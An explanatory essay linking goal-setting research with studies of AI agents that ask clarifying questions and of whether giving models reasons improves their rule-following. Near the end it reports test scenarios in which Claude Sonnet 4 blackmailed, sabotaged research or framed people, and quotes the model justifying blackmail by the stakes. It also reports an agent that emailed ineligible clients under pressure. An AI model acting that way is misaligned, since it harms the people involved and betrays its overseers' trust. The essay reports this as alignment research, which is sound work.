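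ENGAGE shows that a goal people choose can work better than a standard number. Its groups differed only in how their goals were set and introduced, so it did not test choice against "tell and sell". An assigned goal of 2,000 extra steps might have worked better if a doctor had explained why it suited the particular patient.

In *Comparing 3 Goal-Setting Techniques to Promote Adherence to National Physical Activity Guidelines*, Joseph, Pituch and colleagues (2026) tried out a design for examining the reasons more closely. They gave inactive adults with obesity one of three weekly exercise goals: a fixed 150 minutes, any number the person chose, or 20 percent more than the previous week's activity. A fourth group had no stated goal. All four groups had the same kind of planning sessions with trained staff.

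Of the 24 participants, 21 completed the six months. The trial tested whether the method was workable, and it was far too small to show which goal was best. The researchers plan a larger trial that will also measure self-efficacy, which could show whether people who choose their goals do better because they feel more confident.

### What hard goals do to people's feelings

The 1988 experiments measured commitment and performance. Welsh, Baer and Sessions (2020), in *Hot pursuit*, asked whether hard goals feel different when people set them for themselves. They predicted that hard goals would make people anxious when an organization set them and enthusiastic when people chose their own. They also predicted that anxiety would leave people emotionally exhausted, and that exhausted people would do less beyond their formal duties.

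W. P. Carey Magazine's *The problems with employee performance goals* reports that the first test was a four-wave study completed by 153 police officers and 68 supervisors in two city departments. The officers answered questions about their feelings, and the supervisors reported how much the officers did for others beyond their assigned duties. The results supported the whole chain from the source of the goal to helping.

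Supervisors' reports make the last step more convincing than officers' ratings of their own helpfulness would have. But according to CMA's *Why It's Best When Employees Set Their Own Goals*, each officer had both kinds of goal, and the two may have concerned different things. Missing a department's target can also have worse consequences than missing a private one, so an officer might be anxious about those consequences regardless of who set the target.

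A laboratory experiment with 132 students (152 in CMA's summary) addressed this problem by varying who set the goal. The students had eight minutes to solve as many math problems as they could, and the researchers later asked them to volunteer time to help with the research. The results again supported the model, and students who felt more exhausted also performed worse. This is better evidence that the source of a goal can affect feelings, but it is much less informative about exhaustion at work, since eight minutes of math is unlikely to wear people out as months of police work might.

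For a manager, the finding about helping may be the most important. Suppose the packer reaches an assigned target of 50 but stops showing new colleagues how to use the scanner. The warehouse will record a success, and the manager may not notice the problem until the new packers fall behind. Latham's objection to slower methods that don't raise output is weaker if output doesn't include everything the employer wants.

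Baer advises managers to involve employees more in setting difficult goals. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the research compared self-chosen goals with assigned ones, not with goals set jointly. According to W. P. Carey Magazine, managers might also reduce anxiety by offering more support, or by making clear that failure is part of pursuing a difficult goal. A manager could do both while still assigning the goal.

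### Budgets, fairness and trust

Budgets are a useful test of participation because managers work under them for months and may have to justify missing them. *Goal-setting participation and goal commitment* (Sholihin, Pike and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 54 managers at a fast-growing British financial services company. Managers who had more say in their budgets and non-financial goals were more committed to them.

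The researchers then accounted for how fair the managers thought the company's procedures were and how much they trusted their superiors. The direct link between participation and commitment was no longer significant, and perceived fairness explained the association. This agrees with the earlier budget research but not with Li and Butler's laboratory study, which found no support for fairness as the explanation.

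The difference may come from what people were judging. Sholihin and colleagues asked about the procedures a company uses to evaluate performance, give feedback and decide on rewards. These procedures matter far more to a manager whose pay depends on them than to a student in a short experiment.

The survey is too small to show that participation has no direct effect. With 54 people, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.37. A survey also does not hold goals or explanations constant, and superiors who consult their managers may also explain targets better.

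Sholihin and colleagues also describe Lau and Tan's survey of 152 department heads in Singapore's manufacturing industry, which measured job-related tension instead of commitment. Fairness and trust together accounted for the whole relationship between taking part in budgeting and tension. If that is right, a manager people already trust may be able to assign a hard target without causing much tension, and consulting people would do little to reduce tension if everyone regarded it as a formality.

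### Evidence for assigned goals, or for no difference

In an experiment published in the same year as the joint experiments, 80 people repeated a task several times with either assigned or participatively set goals. After the first trial, everyone received feedback that differed from their goal. People with assigned goals were more committed than those who had helped set theirs, the reverse of what Erez would expect.

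The bigger the gap between feedback and goal, the more people lowered their later goals. The original goals therefore predicted performance less well as the trials went on. The researchers predicted performance better when they also considered commitment, which reflected these revisions.

People may find it easier to revise a goal they helped to set. If the packer and her manager settled on 50 together and she then packs 42, she may feel entitled to renegotiate the goal. If her manager assigned the 50, she may assume that it stands until he or she changes it. She would then look more committed to the assigned goal, partly because she felt less free to change it. When people helped to set their goals, those with a high need for achievement were more committed and performed better than those with a low need.

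*Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) provides the largest body of evidence, a meta-analysis of 384 tests from randomized trials with 16,523 participants. Each test compared a group that had a goal with a similar group that did not. Goals improved behavior by 0.34 standard deviations on average, and the effect did not differ by whether people set the goal themselves, were assigned it, or set it with someone else.

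Their discussion also lists "set by someone else" among the features of the best goals, but the abstract does not. By their count, someone else set the goal in 74 percent of the tests, participants set it in 18 percent, the two set it together in 24 percent, and a combination of self and other set it in 1 percent. These figures total 117 percent, so either the categories overlap or at least one number is wrong.

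Even without that problem, the comparison would be indirect, because the trials randomized whether people had a goal but mostly not who set it. A trial with assigned goals might involve archery, while one with self-set goals might involve losing weight. Two-thirds of the tests used university students, and researchers measured the results only about two weeks later on average. The finding is good evidence that assigned goals work, but much weaker evidence that the source of a goal makes no difference over a year in the same job.

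The comparison also did not hold difficulty constant. In the same meta-analysis, difficult goals improved behavior by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for easy and moderate ones. If all the assigned goals were difficult and all the self-set ones easy, equal effects would mean that setting one's own goal had made up for a disadvantage of 0.20 standard deviations. Epton and colleagues suggest that people may have set poor goals when left to choose, or had too little time to work out good ones with someone else.

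Effects were also 0.41 standard deviations larger when people set their goals publicly, and 0.48 larger for group goals. Neither feature requires giving people a say, since a manager can announce an assigned team target in front of everyone. The results suggest that some of the benefit Lewin attributed to group decisions comes from the group rather than the decision, although trials with group or public goals may have differed in other ways too.

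The effect of goals was also 0.19 standard deviations smaller in studies that asked people about their commitment before the task. Epton and colleagues suggest that the question may make people realize they aren't committed and so put in less effort. If so, commitment questionnaires could have affected performance in some of the experiments on who should set goals.

### Choosing alone and agreeing together

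ENGAGE and *Hot pursuit* both favor self-chosen goals, but Erez had defended shared ones. People who choose a goal alone have full control and don't have to argue with anybody. Agreeing on a goal with a manager leaves them less control, but they may learn something from the conversation, and the manager can object if the goal is too low. They may also feel more obliged to keep an agreement than a private resolution.

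Fan, Gómez-Miñambres and Smithers (2019), in *Make It Too Difficult and I'll Give-Up*, offer a simple model of why self-chosen goals may be too low. A worker's output, y, depends on her pay for each unit, α, her commitment, β, and her goal, g:

y = α + βg

A harder goal raises a worker's output until she reaches the limit of what she can produce. But she dislikes effort and gets satisfaction from beating her goal, so if she chooses the goal herself, she does best by setting it at α/(2 − β), half of what she will produce.

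Suppose the packer packs 40 orders an hour without a goal (α = 40) and her limit is above 60. The table applies the model to four ways of setting her goal, with the added assumption that a curt assignment halves her commitment. Fan and colleagues do not make this assumption.

| How the goal is set | Goal | Commitment (β) | Orders packed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses it alone | 25 | 0.4 | 50 |
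| She and the manager agree on it | 45 | 0.4 | 58 |
| The manager assigns and explains it | 50 | 0.4 | 60 |
| The manager assigns it curtly | 50 | 0.2 | 50 |

With these numbers, the manager gains from assigning a harder goal only if the packer stays committed to it. Real people seldom aim for half of what they expect to do, so the sizes of the differences mean little. But the example shows how self-chosen goals could lead to the same performance as curtly assigned ones, and worse performance than shared ones, even if choosing does protect commitment. ENGAGE reduced the risk of low goals by requiring every participant to choose at least 1,000 extra steps. This minimum made the process closer to agreeing on a goal than to choosing one freely.

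Fan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which students added numbers over several rounds, alternating between goals they chose and goals the experimenters assigned. Students who had reached earlier goals did better in later rounds. The researchers recommend starting new employees on realistic assigned goals and letting them set their own after some success. On this view, the best method depends on how long someone has been doing the work, which a single-session experiment could easily miss.

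Self-chosen goals do not always help. Fan and colleagues cite a study in which van Lent found no benefit from personal goals among college students who could revise them. The ENGAGE participants could also revise their goals, but the researchers set a minimum goal, and a step counter recorded every day that participants fell short.

### Why time and stakes could matter

An explanation may also become less convincing over time. In a half-hour experiment, a student who hears that a goal is attainable has little opportunity to find out otherwise, but the packer has a month. If her manager says that 50 is realistic and she still averages 43 after three weeks, she has reason to doubt both the number and the manager. A manager who regularly discusses the target with her can find out why she is missing it and change it.

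This could explain why "tell and sell" matched participation among students making class schedules but fell behind it among the photocopier technicians. The technicians also had more reason to care, since the system would measure their own work. But comparing a single explanation with months of consultation doesn't show that having a say made the difference. A manager who assigns targets can also return every week to explain them again, listen to complaints and correct mistakes, although this starts to give the packer a say.

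## Clarifying questions and joint task specification by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. When it asks about its instructions before carrying them out, it helps define the task. This resembles the exchange of information that Locke came to see as the main benefit of participation. The user knows the purpose of the work, the agent may have more information about the code or data, and a question lets them combine what each has.

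Requests to agents are often underspecified, meaning they leave out something the agent needs to do what the user wants. Suppose the warehouse manager asks a coding agent for a program that reports how many orders each packer completes per day. The night shift runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., so "per day" could mean per shift or from midnight to midnight. The second reading would split each night packer's shift between two days.

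### From a gap to a question

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent's job into detecting that information is missing, asking for it, and using the answer. Before asking, the agent also has to judge whether the missing information is worth a question.

An agent often has to look around before it can detect a gap in a request. The manager's request seems complete until the agent opens the records and finds orders packed at two in the morning. To measure how much this matters, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted gaps in database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description.

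Next, the agent has to estimate how likely it is to guess wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. It can then ask, or assume an answer and carry on. If it assumes that "per day" means per shift, it can at least mention this when it delivers the program, so that the manager can object. Finally, it has to use what it learns, because an agent that asks the right question and gets a clear answer can still write a program that splits the night shift at midnight.

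### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists have a rule for such choices, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. One should pay for information when it is expected to improve the decision by more than it costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule to language models:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

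VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be in that case. V(b) is the expected value of the best action the agent could take now. The second line is the value of the best action after hearing an answer y to a question q, averaged over the possible answers, minus the value of acting now. The agent should ask q when VoI(q) is greater than c, the burden the question places on the user.

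Suppose the coding agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the manager wants totals per shift. The right program would save the manager 60 minutes, while the wrong one would waste 20.

| Program the agent writes | If the manager wants shifts (70%) | If the manager wants calendar days (30%) | Expected minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals per shift | 60 | −20 | 36 |
| Totals per calendar day | −20 | 60 | 4 |

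If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to write the program for shifts, which saves 36 minutes on average. A clear answer would let it save 60 minutes every time, an average gain of 24. If the manager takes three minutes to read and answer the question, asking still saves 21 minutes more on average.

Whether the agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as its uncertainty. A wrong guess here is 80 minutes worse than a right one, so a three-minute question saves time on average whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 3.75 percent. If the program also deleted records permanently, and a wrong guess were 1,000 minutes worse, the agent should ask whenever that chance was above 0.3 percent. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90 percent sure" would make the agent ask too often in some cases and too rarely in others.

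A question can also reduce uncertainty without being worth asking. The agent may not know who will read the report, but if it would write the same program for any reader, the answer has no value. Unreliable answers are worth less. If the manager misunderstood the question one time in ten, the answer would be worth 16 minutes instead of 24.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that users can often correct a wrong guess afterwards. If the manager would spot the split shifts at once and fix the problem with a sentence, a wrong guess might waste only five minutes. A 30 percent chance of losing five minutes is an expected loss of 1.5 minutes, which is less than the loss from asking, so the agent should just write the program.

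Their system, REVOIR, has a language model list what the user might mean, weight each interpretation, and simulate answers to possible questions. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences to draw on, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 50 to 52 percent, about the same as an agent that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

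Dong and colleagues' version matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across tasks ranging from a guessing game to medical diagnosis. But the calculation depends on the model's list of possibilities. If that list omits the possibility that "per day" means per shift, the formula will give no value to asking about it.

### What missing details cost and what questions recover

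Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model rewrite 500 real software problems as vague summaries. Agents worked from the full description, from the summary alone, or from the summary with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full description. Agents that could ask questions solved up to 74 percent more problems than they did with the summary alone, and between 54 and 89 percent as many as they did with the full description.

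These figures probably overstate the benefit of asking questions somewhat, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and agents with the full description did not get this help. Another limitation is that the models are from 2024 and 2025.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, ran a harder and more recent test. They built 100 tasks from software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before writing the software. A task counted as solved only if the software passed every test. For two models, Li and colleagues also varied how the agent could get the missing details:

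| Tasks solved (percent) | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6 | 5 |
| Questions before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Questions alternating with coding | 26 | 13 |
| All requirements supplied at the start | 75 | 71 |

Leaving out details lowered the performance of the two models, Luna and Flash, by 69 and 66 percentage points respectively. When the models asked questions before they started coding, Luna recovered 62 percent of the loss and Flash recovered 52 percent.

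The bottom row is the most relevant to the dispute over participation. Agents that received all the requirements but had no say in the task did much better than agents that helped work out the requirements. Better information would explain the gains from asking, which are not evidence of stronger commitment. A client who could list every requirement in advance would get better results by doing so, much as a manager who already knows the faster method can just announce it. Most clients can't list them all because they don't know which details the programmer will need.

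Asking questions fell short of full recovery partly because the agents stopped too soon. Across nine models, agents ended the conversation with an average of only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements fully stated. Agents also misused some of what they had learned. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error when it received malformed data, but the program it wrote converted some malformed data into a valid empty list without reporting an error.

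Luna and Flash are cheap models that cost about ten cents a task, so the strongest models may recover a different share. GPT-6 Astra solved 67 percent of the tasks after asking questions, but Li and colleagues did not test it in the other conditions. The simulated client was also unusually helpful. It knew all the requirements and never lost patience, and another model checked its replies before the agent saw them.

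Li and colleagues instructed their agents to clarify important details, which makes it easier for the agents to decide whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues tested that decision more directly with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent could not fill by guessing or searching. A simulated colleague supplied a missing detail only if the agent asked about it specifically, and the agent needed every detail to succeed. This standard is demanding because an agent with an independent 80 percent chance of noticing each gap will find all four in a typical task only about 41 percent of the time.

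When *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* came out in April 2026, leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks with all the information, and 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide what to ask. Newer models do better when information is missing. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' page for the benchmark, Muse Wonder solves 79.7 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 65.3 percent, while GPT-5.4, one of the models in the original test, solves 9.7 percent. The best agents now do about as well with missing details as the April models did with all the information.

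Agents ask less readily in other settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. Users left out requirements mostly when they wanted the agent to find information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, while no other model asked in more than 5 percent. The instructions may explain some of the contrast, since Trinh and colleagues told their agents to consult an available, knowledgeable person when stuck.

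### Why training rewards guessing, and how to change it

Developers commonly train language models on ratings of individual responses, given by people or by another model that predicts people's judgments. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this favors immediate answers. A finished draft looks more helpful than a question about what it should contain, even if the user will have to rewrite the draft. Benchmarks have had the same bias. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked.

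Suppose a model's guess satisfies the user 40 percent of the time, and asking first would raise this to 90 percent. If developers score only the first response, a guess averages 0.4 and a question gets 0, so the model learns not to ask. If they instead score the finished work and subtract 0.1 when the user has to answer a question, guessing still averages 0.4 but asking averages 0.8.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in the second way. For each possible response, another model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The response's reward was the average score of these conversations. Each score combined task success, a penalty for length, and a rating of how well the model engaged with the user. A question could now earn a high reward because of what happened after the user answered it.

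The trained model solved 16.5 percent of a set of difficult math problems and 13.0 percent of coding problems, compared with 11.0 and 9.3 percent for the original model. Telling the original model to ask questions raised its scores to 12.5 and 11.0 percent, but it sometimes asked when nothing was unclear. Most of this research doesn't involve real people, but in one study 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent.

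Rewarding a model for asking questions can easily make it ask too many, so Trinh and colleagues penalized useless ones. Their model gained 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward for the share of gaps it had found. Both its questions and its success rate improved. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and training on programming helped with database tasks, which suggests that the model had learned something general about noticing gaps.

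Researchers have since refined what such training rewards. *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases the reward on which kinds of missing information most affect a software task and which questions users can answer. *CLEAT* (2026) trains a model on the value of its questions. The resulting agent asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary for about 84 percent of all instructions, vague and complete. The second figure is more informative because an agent that always asked would score 100 percent on the first.

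### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 real-world sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Questions should be more useful when there is more to find out, and the human programmers likewise benefited from discussing goals only when the programs were complex.

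The company also classified the reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first and third reasons clearly involve deciding what the task is, and together they account for about half the stops. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). The agent presumably should have asked about some of these things, though users may have noticed them only after seeing the work go wrong.

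Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so these results may not apply to other companies' agents. Claude itself classified the sessions, and the frequency of its questions doesn't show whether they were good. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that a feature making it plan before coding may have affected the figures.

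### The case against asking

Every question takes the user's attention, often from something else. People need time to get back to what they were doing, so a question that takes ten seconds to answer may delay them by several minutes. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure can give the user more work than it saves, particularly if the user delegated the task to avoid thinking about it.

Many questions are also unnecessary. Of the 609 questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out, 53 percent were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements may have been sensible checks before an important action, but a user who has just explained what she wants will probably find them irritating.

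Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested how limiting agents' questions affects their performance. In simulated customer service with eight models, a limit of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73 percent, while agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13 percent with little loss of reward. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few questions, at least in customer service. A limit of three would work badly on Trinh and colleagues' tasks, where missing a fourth gap means failure.

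The timing of questions also matters. Li and colleagues' agents did much worse when they could alternate between asking and coding, perhaps because they confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Trinh and colleagues found that agents miss most gaps unless they can explore first. These findings are compatible if agents inspect the files before they ask, and ask before they build anything, as Li and colleagues' more successful agents could. The best models in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study also explored first, and they learned about as much as competing models with fewer questions. Following this order won't reveal problems that appear only once the program is running.

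Asking questions early is least useful when users don't yet know what they want. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a simulated shopper who wants a simple A-line dress with no hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions before it showed her any dresses. She could answer only some of them, and the agent asked about pockets several times. Once it described actual dresses, she discovered preferences she hadn't been able to state, and the agent found the right dress on its last turn.

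For such a user, the agent would do better to show a few options or a rough draft. The same may be true of the warehouse manager, who might have no opinion about how to count a day until seeing a night packer listed with half a shift's work. A quick sample report in both formats would let the manager choose. Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, which is a question of this kind. Asking first is better when a draft would take a lot of work to produce or the agent's first action is hard to undo, since the user's correction may come too late.

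## Whether giving reasons helps AI models follow instructions

An agent has less need to ask questions if the user explains what the task is for. In the 1988 scheduling experiment, an explanation also made students more committed to an assigned goal, and it might similarly help a language model follow an instruction more reliably.

Giving a model the reason for an instruction may provide information that settles cases the instruction doesn't cover. It may also make the model pursue the instruction more strongly, even in cases the instruction already covers. There is little direct evidence on either effect, because few researchers have given models the same instruction with and without a reason.

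### What a reason can tell a model

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to explain why an instruction matters. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and won't be able to pronounce them.

Suppose the warehouse manager uses a model to write packing instructions that packers hear through a headset. If the manager only bans ellipses, the model might write "Aisle 4 → 7, 3 × 500 ml", which obeys the rule but may come out garbled. If the manager also explains the reason for the ban, the model can infer that arrows and multiplication signs cause the same trouble, and write "Go from aisle 4 to aisle 7 and take three 500-milliliter bottles." The manager then doesn't have to think of every symbol in advance. The model can also infer that the ban doesn't apply to printed labels, where ellipses do no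 harm.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model what larger task a request belongs to, who the work is for and what the output will let them do. Anthropic says this helps the model connect the request to relevant information instead of guessing at the user's intent. The guide gives no measurements. *Think Before You Act* (2026) also recommends giving agents reasons for their rules, but it relies on research into why people comply, which may not carry over to models.

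There is some evidence that models can use a rule's purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models' judgments of whether someone had broken a rule depended on the rule's purpose as well as its wording. However, a model that can tell when someone has broken a rule won't necessarily follow the rule itself.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) shows that missing information can do a lot of damage, though it tested leaving out a rule rather than the reason for one. An agent emailed quarterly updates for a fictional asset manager in Hong Kong while the agent's boss sent six messages pressing for more recipients. When the prompt specified which clients were eligible, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. (The abstract gives 2 of 15, apparently the figure for milder pressure.) Without that rule, it did so in 13 of 15 runs,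 and once emailed 220 people.

### The same instruction with and without a reason

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of instructions with and without reasons. The study used 86 programming tasks from projects that already had a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and added one rule to each file. The rule required a particular comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. A second version also gave a reason, which was that a code-audit system uses the comment to find functions that agents have touched. A run counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

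| Runs that followed the rule (percent) | Rule alone | Rule with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Giving the reason barely changed Opus 5's rate, tripled gpt-oss-120b's low rate and cut Sonnet 5's rate by 22 percentage points. The last two differences were statistically significant, and the overall pattern looks very different from the 1988 result.

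Tsuchida and colleagues tried only one wording of each version, so their results don't establish that giving reasons made Sonnet 5 less likely to comply. Wording can greatly affect compliance even when no reason is given. When they rephrased the same rule as a ban on functions that lacked the comment, Sonnet 5 complied in only 17.3 percent of runs.

gpt-oss-120b did better when given the reason, even though the rule already specifies exactly what to write and where, leaving no gap for the reason to fill. This hints that reasons have some other effect, though not necessarily a motivational one. Adding a comment takes almost no work, so an agent that leaves it out has probably lost track of the rule among its other instructions. The reason may have helped by making the rule longer and therefore harder to overlook.

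Some reasons make models less likely to follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier of printer toner. A regulation in the prompt required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. With only the rule in the prompt, ten models always complied, and the other two did so 96 and 83 percent of the time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still always complied, but the other seven complied less often. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100 to 34 percent.

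A fine is normally a reason to obey, but this one also implied that breaking the rule would be profitable, since doing so saves $2,400 and costs only $240 on average if one buyer in ten gets caught. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine.

### Emotional appeals, tips and threats

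If reasons motivate models, purely motivational wording might help too. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) seemed to show that it does. Li, Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts for six models and reported relative gains of 8 percent on one set of tasks and 115 percent on another.

The average gains are much smaller. Across all 11 additions, the mean score rose from 51.65 to 51.98 on the first set and from 10.16 to 10.61 on the second. When the prompts for the first set also contained worked examples, it rose from 47.97 to 50.02. Picking the best addition after seeing the results makes the gains look larger, because even if the 11 scores differed only by chance, the top one would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. Relative gains also exaggerate changes from a very low score.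 On the second set, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means human expert performance, Llama 2 went from 0.06 to 1.56, which is 26 times as high but still close to random guessing.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School later tested this kind of wording with far more repetition in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (2025). They gave five models 198 doctoral-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Each model answered every question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight variations, which included an offer of a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy.

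Only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were significant on the science questions, and 10 of 40 on the engineering questions. Most of the effects were small. The biggest gain was close to 10 percentage points, when Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the engineering questions after a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. No other model showed a comparable gain. An email threatening to shut the model down sharply lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores because they responded to the email instead of the question.

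Accuracy on individual questions changed by as much as 36 percentage points, but chance could explain some of these changes. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, its accuracy on two sets of 25 runs will differ by at least that much 1 to 2 percent of the time. Each model's science results contain 1,584 comparisons, so even if only a tenth involve such questions, chance alone should produce a few differences this large.

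*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with three other models and six benchmarks. Opening a prompt with a sentence expressing happiness, anger or another emotion usually changed accuracy very little, although the effects varied more on questions about social situations. Stronger emotional wording made only a modest difference.

One experiment came closer to "tell and sell". In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models programming tasks with different kinds of persuasion. In the version they call rational persuasion, they told the models that a fix would keep the system stable and prevent later errors. This adds little that a programmer could use, since the plain prompt already asked for a patch that resolved the issue and passed the tests. They cite research on people in which rational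 persuasion is associated with better work and pressure with worse work. In models, they mainly found that some kinds of persuasion, particularly urgent ones, were associated with less correct and less secure code.

These tests share a weakness as evidence about motivation. A model that doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question won't find it just by being told that someone's career is at stake. The packer can pack more orders by working harder, so a comparable test would use tasks that a model can do but tends to skimp on.

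### Reasons taught in training

A developer can also teach reasons during training, so that later prompts don't have to repeat them. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to behave and explains why.

Examples of good behavior alone may not be enough, because they can fit several rules. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) notes that in data where people choose the better of two responses, the same choice could rest on unrelated or even conflicting reasons. A model trained on examples in which an assistant refuses to give a caller a packer's home address may learn to protect people's privacy, or it may learn never to give out addresses. The two lessons lead to different answers when the packer asks which address the company has for her.

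The clearest experiments on adding reasons come from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data:

| Additional training | Rate of such actions in the test |
|---|---|
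| None | 22% |
| An assistant behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 3% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, with responses revised to fit the constitution | About 1% |

The second and third kinds of data both showed an assistant declining to do wrong. For the third kind, the researchers gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions about matters such as honesty and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. These responses were more likely than the second kind to explain the assistant's choice.

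The advice data are the most informative about new situations. In these data, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the test the model has to act. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process) worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of reasoned responses to situations resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior. Training a model merely to behave well in situations like the test improved its results on the test but not on other audits.

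In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. This cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the documents did not mention the test.

However, Kutasov and colleagues changed more than the reasons. The extra instructions could also have made the responses more cautious or more open. The quality of the responses mattered too. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, the rate of bad actions was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models, and acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

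*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tested a related method, training models to reason about whatever principles a prompt contains. When the principles had not appeared in training, judges preferred the trained models' responses in 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons with models that were only given the principles in a system prompt. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. These results support teaching models to reason about principles, but the paper compared this training with prompting, not with training on behavior alone.

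### Information or motivation

For prompts, the evidence fits the informational explanation better. Models can use a rule's stated purpose to interpret it, and emotional wording that tells them nothing about the task has small or erratic effects. The improvement in gpt-oss-120b is an exception, but the evidence for it comes from one sentence and one rule.

The training results are harder to interpret. In one response to the blackmail test before training, the model acknowledged that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then gave the high stakes as a reason to go ahead. In a response after training on the advice data, it considered the same option and rejected it as manipulative and unethical. Training seems to have changed how much weight the model gave to information it already had, which is closer to motivation than to information. But training may also have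 taught the model a principle that it could apply here, such as that a good goal doesn't justify every means.

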